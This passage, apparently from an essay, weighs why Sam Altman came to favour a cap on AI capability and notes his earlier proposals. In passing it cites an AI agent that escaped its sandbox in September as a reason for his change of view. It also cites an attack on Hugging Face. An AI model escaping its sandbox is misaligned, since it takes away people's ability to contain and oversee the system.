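The remark fits the theory that evidence changed Altman's mind better than it fits the others. He has favoured technology and wide access for most of his career, so he would need a strong reason to ask for a cap on capability. The attack on Hugging Face and the agent that escaped its sandbox in September gave him one. He would have had a financial reason to oppose a cap, because OpenAI was still selling ever stronger models. If he had only wanted to please worried listeners, he would probably have said he had always agreed with them.

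Altman's remark may, however, have been aimed at people who distrust regulation, since presenting oneself as a reluctant convert is an effective way to win them over. His position was also less new than he made it sound. In 2015 he wanted the law to require that the first superhuman AI have almost no effect on the world, and in May 2023 he proposed that the leading developers agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year.
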